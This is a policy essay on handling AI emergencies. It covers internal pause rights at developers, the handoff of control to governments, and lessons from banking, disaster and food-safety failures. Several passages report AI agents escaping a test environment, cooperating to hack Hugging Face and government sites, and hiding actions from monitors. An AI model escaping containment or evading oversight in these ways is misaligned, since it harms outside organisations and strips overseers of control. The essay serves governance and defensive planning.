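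When harm doubles every few minutes, only an automatic system may be fast enough. Power grids already use automatic relays that can cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. But during the 2003 blackout, other relays disconnected overloaded lines as if they had short-circuited, which spread the outage. An automatic pause for AI could also trigger by mistake. An attacker might set it off deliberately to disable hospital software, and a capable model might learn to stay just below the threshold. An automatic system should therefore be able to suspend only a single agent or customer account, for perhaps 15 minutes, while it alerts the duty officer. A person should decide whether to pause the model for everyone.

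## How does the decision pass between AI developers and governments?

The developer of an AI model usually makes the first decision in an incident, because it can read the record of what the model did and switch it off without asking anybody. A government can't decide anything until it learns of the incident. But in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, the FBI heard about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. No American law sets a general point at which the decision passes from the developer to the government.

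How much the developer can do depends on where the model runs. It can stop a model that it hosts or one that it uses only for internal research, which outsiders may not know exists. Nobody can recall published weights. The developer can issue a warning and ask hosting sites to delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep running and copying it. A government that wants a say over such a model therefore needs to be involved before the weights are published.

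### Who may pause a model inside a company

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a designee. A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company makes recommendations, a board committee oversees safety, and the board can reverse management's decision. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave such decisions jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 gives them to the company's governance bodies.

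The frameworks contain less about governments. In 2025 Anthropic committed to notifying a US government body when a model needed more than its basic level of protection. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI's framework deals mainly with public disclosure and outside testing. These provisions concern a model's capabilities, so they are little help to an engineer who wants to know whom to call after an incident.

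A company can also change its framework or decide what it means. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The same month, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company still planned to release the model broadly, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers.

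These frameworks suit planned decisions, such as whether to release a model next month. When an alert arrives at the weekend, whoever is on call makes the decision.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found out about the same hack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was meant to be sealed, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

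| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
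| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has hacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the model mainly responsible |

All three alerts came on a weekend. The last reached OpenAI at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. Responders began stopping the tests at 10:37. Between those times, the agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems.

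The decision on 27 June is hard to defend because stopping a test costs so little. Suppose a day's delay would have cost $100,000 and letting the test run risked $20 million of damage. By the threshold formula used earlier, stopping was worthwhile if the probability of that damage exceeded about 0.5%. No patients or customers depend on an internal test, so the person on call should be free to stop one on a suspicion.

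Restarting the tests on 7 July did more harm, because by the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what another team had seen in May, so they repaired a server without realising that the models were cooperating with each other. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", including who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

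Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI knew from 19 July that its agents were misbehaving, but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked about them.

Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after the hacked company had contacted the FBI, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. After OpenAI's announcement, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had received a briefing, as reported in Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped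 containment*. It is unclear from the official's remark whether the briefing came before the announcement.

By their own accounts, the companies contained the incident themselves. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI ended the tests, locked away the models' weights, and regularly briefed its board's safety committee on the new controls (OpenAI (2026)). OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day.

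But OpenAI's first shutdown was incomplete. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was down, yet on 29 July the company found another version and shut it down too. Before accepting that a model is fully offline, the official who ordered the shutdown should ask how the developer searched for other copies.

### What other developers disclosed

The day before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, it described another incident, in which it had itself decided to pause an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions the pause.

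Similar incidents at other developers soon came to light. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Developers largely decided for themselves when to go public and how much to reveal.

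Telling the public is also different from telling a victim, who may need to change passwords that night. OpenAI promised to directly contact the owners of other services where its models had used exposed accounts, but a developer can do this only if it has noticed what its model did. Otherwise, as with Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, the victim may go weeks without knowing that an AI model caused a strange event.

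AI incidents sometimes affected governments. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Days later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described further cases found in two public collections of web records. Agents had made crude, failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national library and archives. They had also probed sites belonging to the White House and several federal departments. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained any non-public information.

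The harm was slight, but outside researchers working from public records found activity against government departments. Developers have much better records of what their own agents do, and could search them for contact with government systems. They could report any contact to one federal office, which could then warn the agencies concerned.

### A request to pause research

In early December 2026 the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg relayed the New York Times report of the request in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

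The two companies answered on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The companies therefore held the decision. The NSA had made a request, but it has no general power to stop private research. Export controls might have given the Commerce Department some leverage, as they did in June, but they restrict what a company shares with foreigners and would be a poor way to stop American employees from doing mathematics in the United States.

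The companies had also made the first decision, to tell the government at all. In July Anthropic had handled less sensitive findings on its own when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. In both cases the government depended on Anthropic's judgement of how dangerous its own discovery was.

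It also remains undecided when to warn the people who use the weak cryptography. They may need years to replace it, but an early warning could also help attackers. The NSA has a conflict of interest here because it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers banks may be useful to it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would gain little time, and that time would be useful only if somebody used it to repair the weak systems.

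### Systems that the military cannot afford to lose

Governments sometimes want to keep AI systems running. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, one of its aims is to prevent suppliers and enemies from being able to "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system in use without the government's knowledge and agreement. Agencies are to ensure this through contracts or other means. A week after the signing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline.

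The military has good reason to want this assurance, because a unit that uses an AI system to plan its supplies or track incoming missiles could lose lives if the system stopped during an operation. Officials had also just had a dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, and they may have worried that a company could use an off switch to win the next dispute. The stakes are growing because eight AI companies agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

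Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been hiding its actions from the software that monitors it. The company cuts off its commercial customers' access to the model within the hour. But the model also runs on a military network, where the contract requires federal approval before the company can disable it. The company may know more about the fault than anyone in the Pentagon, but the Pentagon knows what would happen if the model stopped, so neither should decide without the other's information.

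Because of the word "modify", a developer may need approval to close a dangerous loophole as well as to shut a system down. Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate before asking. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that the memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A developer that had already paused a military system for safety reasons might be reluctant to ask again, even if nobody intended the clause to apply to such cases.

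Contracts could resolve most of this. The military could run its own copy of the model, so that the developer could withdraw the commercial version without affecting the military's. The contract could name an officer, available at any hour, who must approve or refuse the developer's request within an hour of seeing its evidence. An officer who refused would record the reasons and take responsibility for the risk. This fits the memorandum's principle, as Carahsoft summarizes it, that commanders remain responsible for how they use AI. The unit would also need a tested way to work without the model, because otherwise the officer could hardly ever approve a request.

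A statutory shutdown power, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would need to address conflicts with government contracts explicitly. Otherwise, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to stop a model that its Pentagon contract required it to keep running. The order would probably prevail over the contract, but the company's lawyers might have to establish that during an emergency.

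### The White House accord and its task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding.

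These controls could prevent some emergencies. An internal team that checked every alert might have connected what OpenAI's staff saw in May with what they found in July. But the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, cover reports to a company's own board. They do not include a duty to warn the government of an emergency or a procedure for handing a decision to it.

In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

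Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days began that day, the deadline falls in mid-February. The task force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". That part of the report would be a natural place to settle who takes over in an emergency.

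For now, a company could reasonably be unsure whom to call. Clayton leads the task force, the Commerce Secretary issued the June order, and the Kill Switch bill would give the power to the Homeland Security Secretary.

The government's review of new models doesn't fill the gap either. The government asks companies to submit models 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the review wouldn't have covered it.

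### Why each side wants to keep control

Developers can act fastest and understand their models best. An official who orders a shutdown may not know that a narrower step, such as suspending one customer, would be enough. Developers also fear that a government could use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes, and the June order applied to a company already in dispute with the administration. Handing over logs can expose trade secrets and customers' private conversations.

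Governments reply that a developer is judging its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for potentially record stock market listings in September, so each had a financial reason to play down an incident. In the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A government can also compare reports from several companies and may have intelligence it cannot share with them, and voters can remove it if it gets the decision wrong.

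Some people inside the companies want governments to do more. Altman said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on the same day, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, but a government can make all the companies in its jurisdiction pause together.

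The developer should keep the power to stop its own model at any time, subject to special terms for military systems, because a needless pause is usually easier to undo than a model's escape. The case for government control is stronger once other people's systems are at risk, and strongest when the developer wants to switch the model back on.

### A workable handoff

Axios reported in October 2026 that the AI industry had begun planning for the aftermath of a major incident. A company's plan can cover its own staff and customers, but it can't oblige government officials to respond. Developers and governments would have to agree on at least four things before an incident.

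| What to agree | A possible rule | How it might have worked in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Each developer and one government office staff an emergency line day and night, with named deputies | OpenAI reports the takeover of its server on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Evidence | The developer preserves its logs and shares the relevant ones within hours; the office passes on related reports from victims | The office has both companies' reports by 16 July and asks OpenAI to check its agents |
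| Transfer | Control passes when the incident reaches another organisation's systems, or when the developer cannot confirm within an hour that it has stopped the model | The office takes over as soon as OpenAI's agents are the likely cause, perhaps on 17 July |
| Restart | Before the transfer, the developer decides but gives notice; afterwards, it needs the office's consent | OpenAI gives notice before resuming tests on 7 July, and an outsider can ask what has changed |

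This might not have prevented the attack, since the office could have accepted OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed the server. But somebody outside the team could have asked whether the agents had another way out, and Hugging Face might have learned several days sooner who had attacked it.

The official taking over should say so to the developer's duty manager, and both should write down the time and the official's name. From then on the official decides whether the model stays off, who receives a warning and when the emergency ends. The developer's engineers still do the technical work and can take further protective steps without waiting for permission. If the official does not take over, the developer remains in charge and must keep acting.

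Companies could accept most of these rules voluntarily, perhaps as an addition to the accord. The rule on restarting would probably need a statute, because a company under pressure from customers could withdraw from a voluntary promise. A statute could also protect the developer's trade secrets and stop officials from using the logs for unrelated investigations.

Before a restart, the developer should explain what went wrong, what it has changed and how it tested the repair. A technical body such as CAISI should also check the repair, because the engineers who are confident in it are often the ones who wrote it. The official should then have a fixed time to agree or give reasons for refusing, perhaps two days for a model that hospitals use and longer for a research prototype. If the official misses the deadline, a senior colleague should have to decide within a day. The model could come back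 in stages, first without internet access or software tools, so that a mistaken restart would do less damage than the one on 7 July.

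## Why can an emergency end up with nobody responsible for declaring it?

A developer can hand an incident over to a government only if some official has the job of taking it. An emergency can go undeclared because nobody has the authority to declare it, because several bodies have the authority and each waits for another, or because the body with the authority does not know what is happening. These failures look alike from outside, because nothing happens, but they need different remedies. A new legal power helps when nobody has one, but giving it to one more agency may make things worse when several are already waiting for each other.

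### Students on an intercom and fights on camera

In psychology, *diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested it on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students, whose voices were recordings. One voice began to stammer, choke and beg for help, as if having a seizure, and went silent after about two minutes. The student could not find out whether anyone else was responding.

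| Other listeners, besides the victim | Students tested | Sought help before the voice went silent | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

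The victim's chances did not fall as far as the table suggests, because five listeners can help where one could before. If each of *n* people helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is:

1 − (1 − P)^n

This is 85% for one listener, 86% for two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% for five (1 − 0.69⁵), so the victim was about equally likely to have received help by the end of the seizure in all three cases. But after 45 seconds, there was about a 50% chance that a single listener had helped and no chance that anyone in a group of five had.

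Bystanders in real crowds help even more often. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, and help was more likely when more people were present. Unlike the students, these bystanders could see the conflict and each other.

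Government agencies often resemble the students, since a regulator may not know whether another regulator is already dealing with a problem. Each extra passer-by at a fight improves the victim's chances, because any one of them can pull two people apart. Agencies, however, often depend on each other, because one has the evidence, another has the legal power and a third can reach the company. Each extra agency that has to act then makes failure more likely, as with a two-key rule. If four agencies all have to act, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so in time, the response succeeds in only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases.

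Officials also have careers to protect and, unlike strangers on a street, they have legal duties and duty rosters. The experiments therefore offer a plausible reason for official delay, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, and real institutional failures are a better guide.

### Northern Rock, 2007: three authorities and no clear leader

Britain divided responsibility for financial stability among the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks. By Monday 10 September 2007, it was clear that Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, would need an emergency loan from the Bank of England, according to Mayes and Wood's *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*. The authorities planned to announce the loan a week later. The BBC broke the news at 8:30 on Thursday evening, and queues formed outside branches on Friday. The National Audit Office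 (2009) found that customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion within days. The run ended only after the government guaranteed deposits on Monday 17 September.

The Treasury had the formal authority to approve the loan and did so, but nobody was clearly responsible for the response as a whole, including what to tell depositors and what to do if they panicked. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* found that the three authorities had no clear leadership structure and had not planned in advance for announcing the guarantee. The committee thought they should have completed and announced the loan within hours of deciding on it. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said in UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) that the Treasury's lack of preparation for a major bank failure had been evident since 2004.

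Parliament first tried to fix this in 2009 by giving the Bank of England a legal objective for financial stability, but it gave the Bank few tools for achieving it. HM Treasury's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) concluded that such changes had "assigned responsibility without appropriate powers" and made the problem harder to fix. A later Treasury Committee report, described in MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*, complained that formal responsibility had gone from nobody to five different bodies, and that it was still unclear who would act.

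The next attempt, section 58 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, was better. It says the Bank of England "must immediately notify the Treasury" when it sees a material risk that a crisis will need public money. Under HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on resolution planning and financial crisis management* (2017), the Bank runs the response, and the Chancellor decides on any use of public money, however small the sum. If in doubt, the Bank should lean towards notifying. It must then explain its options, including the risks of doing nothing, and tell the Treasury when the danger has passed. Once the Bank has notified the Treasury of a risk to public money, the Chancellor can direct the Bank to act if there is a serious threat to financial stability.

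In March 2023 the Bank of England and the Treasury arranged the sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm to HSBC over a weekend, without public money. That is encouraging, but the bank was small and had a willing buyer, so it was an easier test than Northern Rock.

### Hurricane Katrina, 2005: waiting for a request

American disaster response normally starts locally. A city asks its state for help, and the state asks the federal government. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the House of Representatives' Select Bipartisan Committee, found that this works for most disasters. But Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans, overwhelmed the local officials who were supposed to ask for help.

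The federal plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex let federal agencies send supplies and rescuers without waiting for a state to request them. Michael Chertoff, the Homeland Security Secretary, never invoked it. His department read the annex as covering only disasters that arrive with little or no notice, so the days of forecasts before Katrina counted against using it. The Select Bipartisan Committee pointed out that the annex said only that a catastrophe *may* come without warning.

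State officials were waiting too. Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana understood on Monday that the federal government would provide 500 buses to evacuate New Orleans, but federal officials did not order them until early Wednesday. Each level of government had some authority to find buses, but officials had less reason to hurry if they believed another level was already looking.

Congress's audit office, GAO, found that nobody had been chosen in advance to lead the federal response, despite clear warnings. In extracts published in VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership* (2006), GAO repeated its advice, first given in 1993, that one person answerable to the President should lead in a catastrophe. Some organisations acted early, including the Coast Guard, which went on to rescue more than 33,000 people. Its crews already had the authority and the helicopters, and did not need anyone to settle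 who was in charge.

### Contaminated eggs, 2017: a duty to notify that did not work

Fipronil is an insecticide that farmers in the European Union may not use on animals raised for food. In 2017 investigators found that a cleaning company had used it to kill mites in Dutch poultry houses, and that traces had got into eggs.

Belgium's food safety agency learned of possible fipronil contamination in eggs on 2 June 2017 but did not alert other countries through the EU's rapid alert system until 20 July, almost seven weeks later. The Dutch authorities had received an anonymous tip in November 2016 that someone was using fipronil in poultry houses. They did not pass the tip on, and later explained that they had no sign at the time that fipronil had reached the eggs. Contaminated eggs or egg products turned up in about 45 countries. By luck, the amounts were mostly too small to harm anyone.

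Governments already had a legal duty to report a serious food risk to the network "immediately". But the country that had the information also decided whether the risk was serious. Belgian officials had another reason for silence, since prosecutors were investigating a possible fraud and the case was confidential. Every other country had the authority to take eggs off its shelves, but none had a reason to check them. EU ministers agreed that September that each country should have a designated food safety officer to speed up the exchange of information.

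### An AI incident spread over five countries

Suppose a Brazilian company uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent's developer is in South Korea and runs it on a cloud company's servers in Singapore. One day the agent starts breaking into other companies' accounting systems, and by noon clinics in Kenya and Poland cannot order medicines.

| Country | What people there can see | What its government might do | Why it might wait |
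|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya and Poland | Clinics' ordering systems are failing | Help the clinics disconnect and find other suppliers | It looks like ordinary cybercrime |
| Brazil | One company's agent is behaving oddly | Make the company stop using the agent | Nobody in Brazil is suffering |
| Singapore | One customer's servers are unusually busy | Make the cloud company cut the servers off | The customer is a reputable foreign developer |
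| South Korea | The logs show what the agent did | Make the developer stop the model | Nobody has complained to Seoul |

The governments with the most reason to act are the least able to stop the agent. Singapore and South Korea might each be able to stop it, but each could reasonably expect the other to do so. Nobody has authority over the whole incident. A warning from Nairobi would probably have to pass through police or cyber agencies in two or three countries before reaching an engineer who could act on it.

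Mayes and Wood feared the same for banks. They argued that if three authorities in one country could not coordinate over a domestic lender, a failure involving several countries could be far worse.

### Eight criteria for escalating across borders

Gomez and colleagues have developed the most detailed public rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They compared AI laws with practice in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria.

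| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is that? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
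| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at least "severe"? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it need international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An assessor takes the questions in order. If AI did not help cause the incident, or the incident is out of scope, the assessment ends. If the incident meets the third criterion, the assessor escalates it at once. Otherwise the assessor checks whether to judge it together with similar incidents, then rates the harm on a five-level scale. The assessor escalates if the harm is at level four or five and also needs cross-border containment. For near misses, and for incidents that matter to other countries but are not severe enough to escalate, the assessor issues an alert, which means sharing information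 or offering help. The assessor discards everything else.

The team tried the criteria on ten cases, of which five escalated, two led to alerts and three dropped out. The criteria worked best on sudden, serious events where AI's part was clear, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. They worked less well on harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. No single image would count as a severe incident, so the assessors had to judge the images as a group.

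The result is still puzzling, because Gomez and colleagues say that the case involving the images was escalated because the combined harm was severe enough, but also that it never got above level three in any one category of harm. The assessors apparently relied on their own sense that the case was serious. That was reasonable, but a tired official might have followed the scale and not escalated it.

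The discarded cases are the most relevant to emergencies that nobody is responsible for declaring. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so the case failed the first criterion. The Kenyan clinics could fail it too, because the logs that would show AI's involvement are in South Korea. In another case, OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not warn the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. That case was discarded because the AI had not caused the attack, although a warning might have helped to prevent it.

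Better criteria would not fill these information gaps. Developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it, while hospitals and regulators see the harm but not what led to it. Spotting a pattern across several companies' models would require the companies to pool data. Some cases leave no trace in any developer's records. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among the ten cases. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, therefore recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before setting the thresholds.

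Ten cases are a small sample, and the same team wrote and applied the criteria. A fairer test would be to give the same case files to officials in several countries and see whether they reach the same answers. The criteria also only sort incidents, so somebody still has to receive the result and be obliged to act on it.

### No international body has the job

No international organisation has a mandate to declare an AI emergency. The World Health Organization's Director-General could declare a public health emergency over an outbreak caused by an AI-designed virus, but not over an AI agent disabling payment systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, writes assessments and has no emergency role.

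The UN Security Council comes closest to having the authority to declare an AI emergency for every country. It can declare almost anything a threat to international peace, as it did with Ebola in September 2014, and then impose measures that bind every member state. But its negotiations are slow, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Most frontier developers are based in two of those members, the United States and China, and neither is likely to vote for an order against one of its own companies.

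Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which could help a government that has the authority to declare an emergency but lacks information. However, the Call gives nobody new power to declare one. It also sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

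Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework could name a body to declare emergencies, but governments would have to negotiate that, and in public health they have been reluctant to give up this kind of decision. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep up the pressure. Agreeing on who must call whom is a more realistic goal for the first year than giving an international official the power to declare an emergency.

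### Making somebody responsible

The simplest remedy is a *default owner*. The first public body to receive a credible report would be responsible for the incident until a named official elsewhere accepted it. The owner would not need the power to shut down a model. It would collect the facts, find out who can act, and keep calling until somebody acts. It would need the right to demand quick answers from other agencies, or it would be in the same position as the Bank of England in 2009.

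When one country passes an incident to another, the obvious choice is the developer's home government, which is usually best placed to get the logs and give the developer orders. Bank regulators already do something similar. For each of the largest international banks, the home country's authority runs a crisis group that includes the main foreign regulators. Under this arrangement, Kenya's cyber agency would be responsible for the invoice incident for perhaps half an hour before South Korea took over. If the home government refused to cooperate, responsibility would pass to the country hosting the servers.

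One objection is that an agency might avoid learning about incidents so that it doesn't become responsible for them. A duty to notify upward makes that harder, because whoever has the information must send it on whether or not the recipient wants it. The egg case shows that this duty should depend on facts the sender can check, such as whether an agent is running in another organisation's systems, rather than on whether the sender thinks the risk is serious. It also shows that the duty should allow confidential notice during a criminal investigation.

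A duty like this will produce many false alarms, but checking them takes little time. If an office received ten notices a day and each took half an hour to check, one official could check them all in five hours. Someone would need to monitor the number of notices, because an office that received 200 a day might stop reading them carefully.

The last remedy is a *written refusal*. A body that declines to lead would have to say so within, for example, 30 minutes, give its reason and name the body it thinks should lead instead. It would remain responsible until another body accepted. If two agencies in the same country refused, a senior official chosen in advance would have to pick one of them. Agencies might write cautious, lawyerly refusals, but other bodies would still learn that those agencies were not going to help, which the students on the intercom could not know about each other.

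If the Department of Homeland Security had been required to explain in writing why it was not using its catastrophe plan, it would have had to say, on the weekend before Katrina made landfall, that forecasters had seen the hurricane coming. Somebody in the White House or Louisiana would probably have objected while there was still time to send buses.

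## What do proposals for AI emergencies recommend, and how could the powers be abused?

Most published proposals for AI emergencies would improve the warnings and advice that reach a government. They contain much less about which official should act on the advice, who stands in for that official, and who ends any emergency measures. Filling those gaps would give someone power they could misuse.

### Many advisers, few deciders

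In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with a model that escaped human control, stolen model weights, and users who bypassed a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They proposed an emergency unit to alert national security advisers, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, and inspectors stationed inside companies. They did not settle who would act on an alert, and asked the government to clarify each agency's responsibilities.

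Later proposals mostly strengthen the advisers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a paper by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and raising its budget to $59.2 million a year, from between $10 million and $20 million in 2025. But more money would not bring in experts quickly. The legal research group LawAI found in 2025 that most people with the right skills work outside government, and that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. It proposed a reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances, but left open whether the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST should run it.

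Chatham House recommends that AI institutes have formal crisis roles and that governments prepare powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data and temporarily restrict an AI system. But whoever judges whether the conditions are met effectively decides whether the powers take effect.

Ortega would give one agency most of the work. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, if a developer claimed that its model could not help amateurs find and exploit software flaws, and an untrained researcher then used the model to do so, the developer would have to report this even if nobody was harmed. The agency could coordinate containment,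 investigate, and make all relevant developers improve their security.

This definition includes near misses that casualty thresholds exclude. However, a developer could write claims so vague that few events would weaken them. The scheme also covers only models released to the public, so it would not have applied to the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Australia's government plans to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, which assigns a leader to each type of hazard but does not include AI as a type. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors warn that officials might treat an AI incident as a cyber incident, defined as one affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects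 none of these. Grundy and Sadler want a separate AI category and a plan that provides "clarity about who can authorise what". They cite China as the model, although China's plan does not name a lead body.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response. They expect developers to prepare fast containment measures and practise escalation. CNAS wants the White House science office and the National Security Council to lead a group that would write playbooks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* describes the playbooks as listing the government's powers and how a warning reaches decision-makers.

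The table compares the main recommendations.

| Proposal | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A new emergency unit | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Somani and colleagues | Nobody named | Nobody named | Developers |
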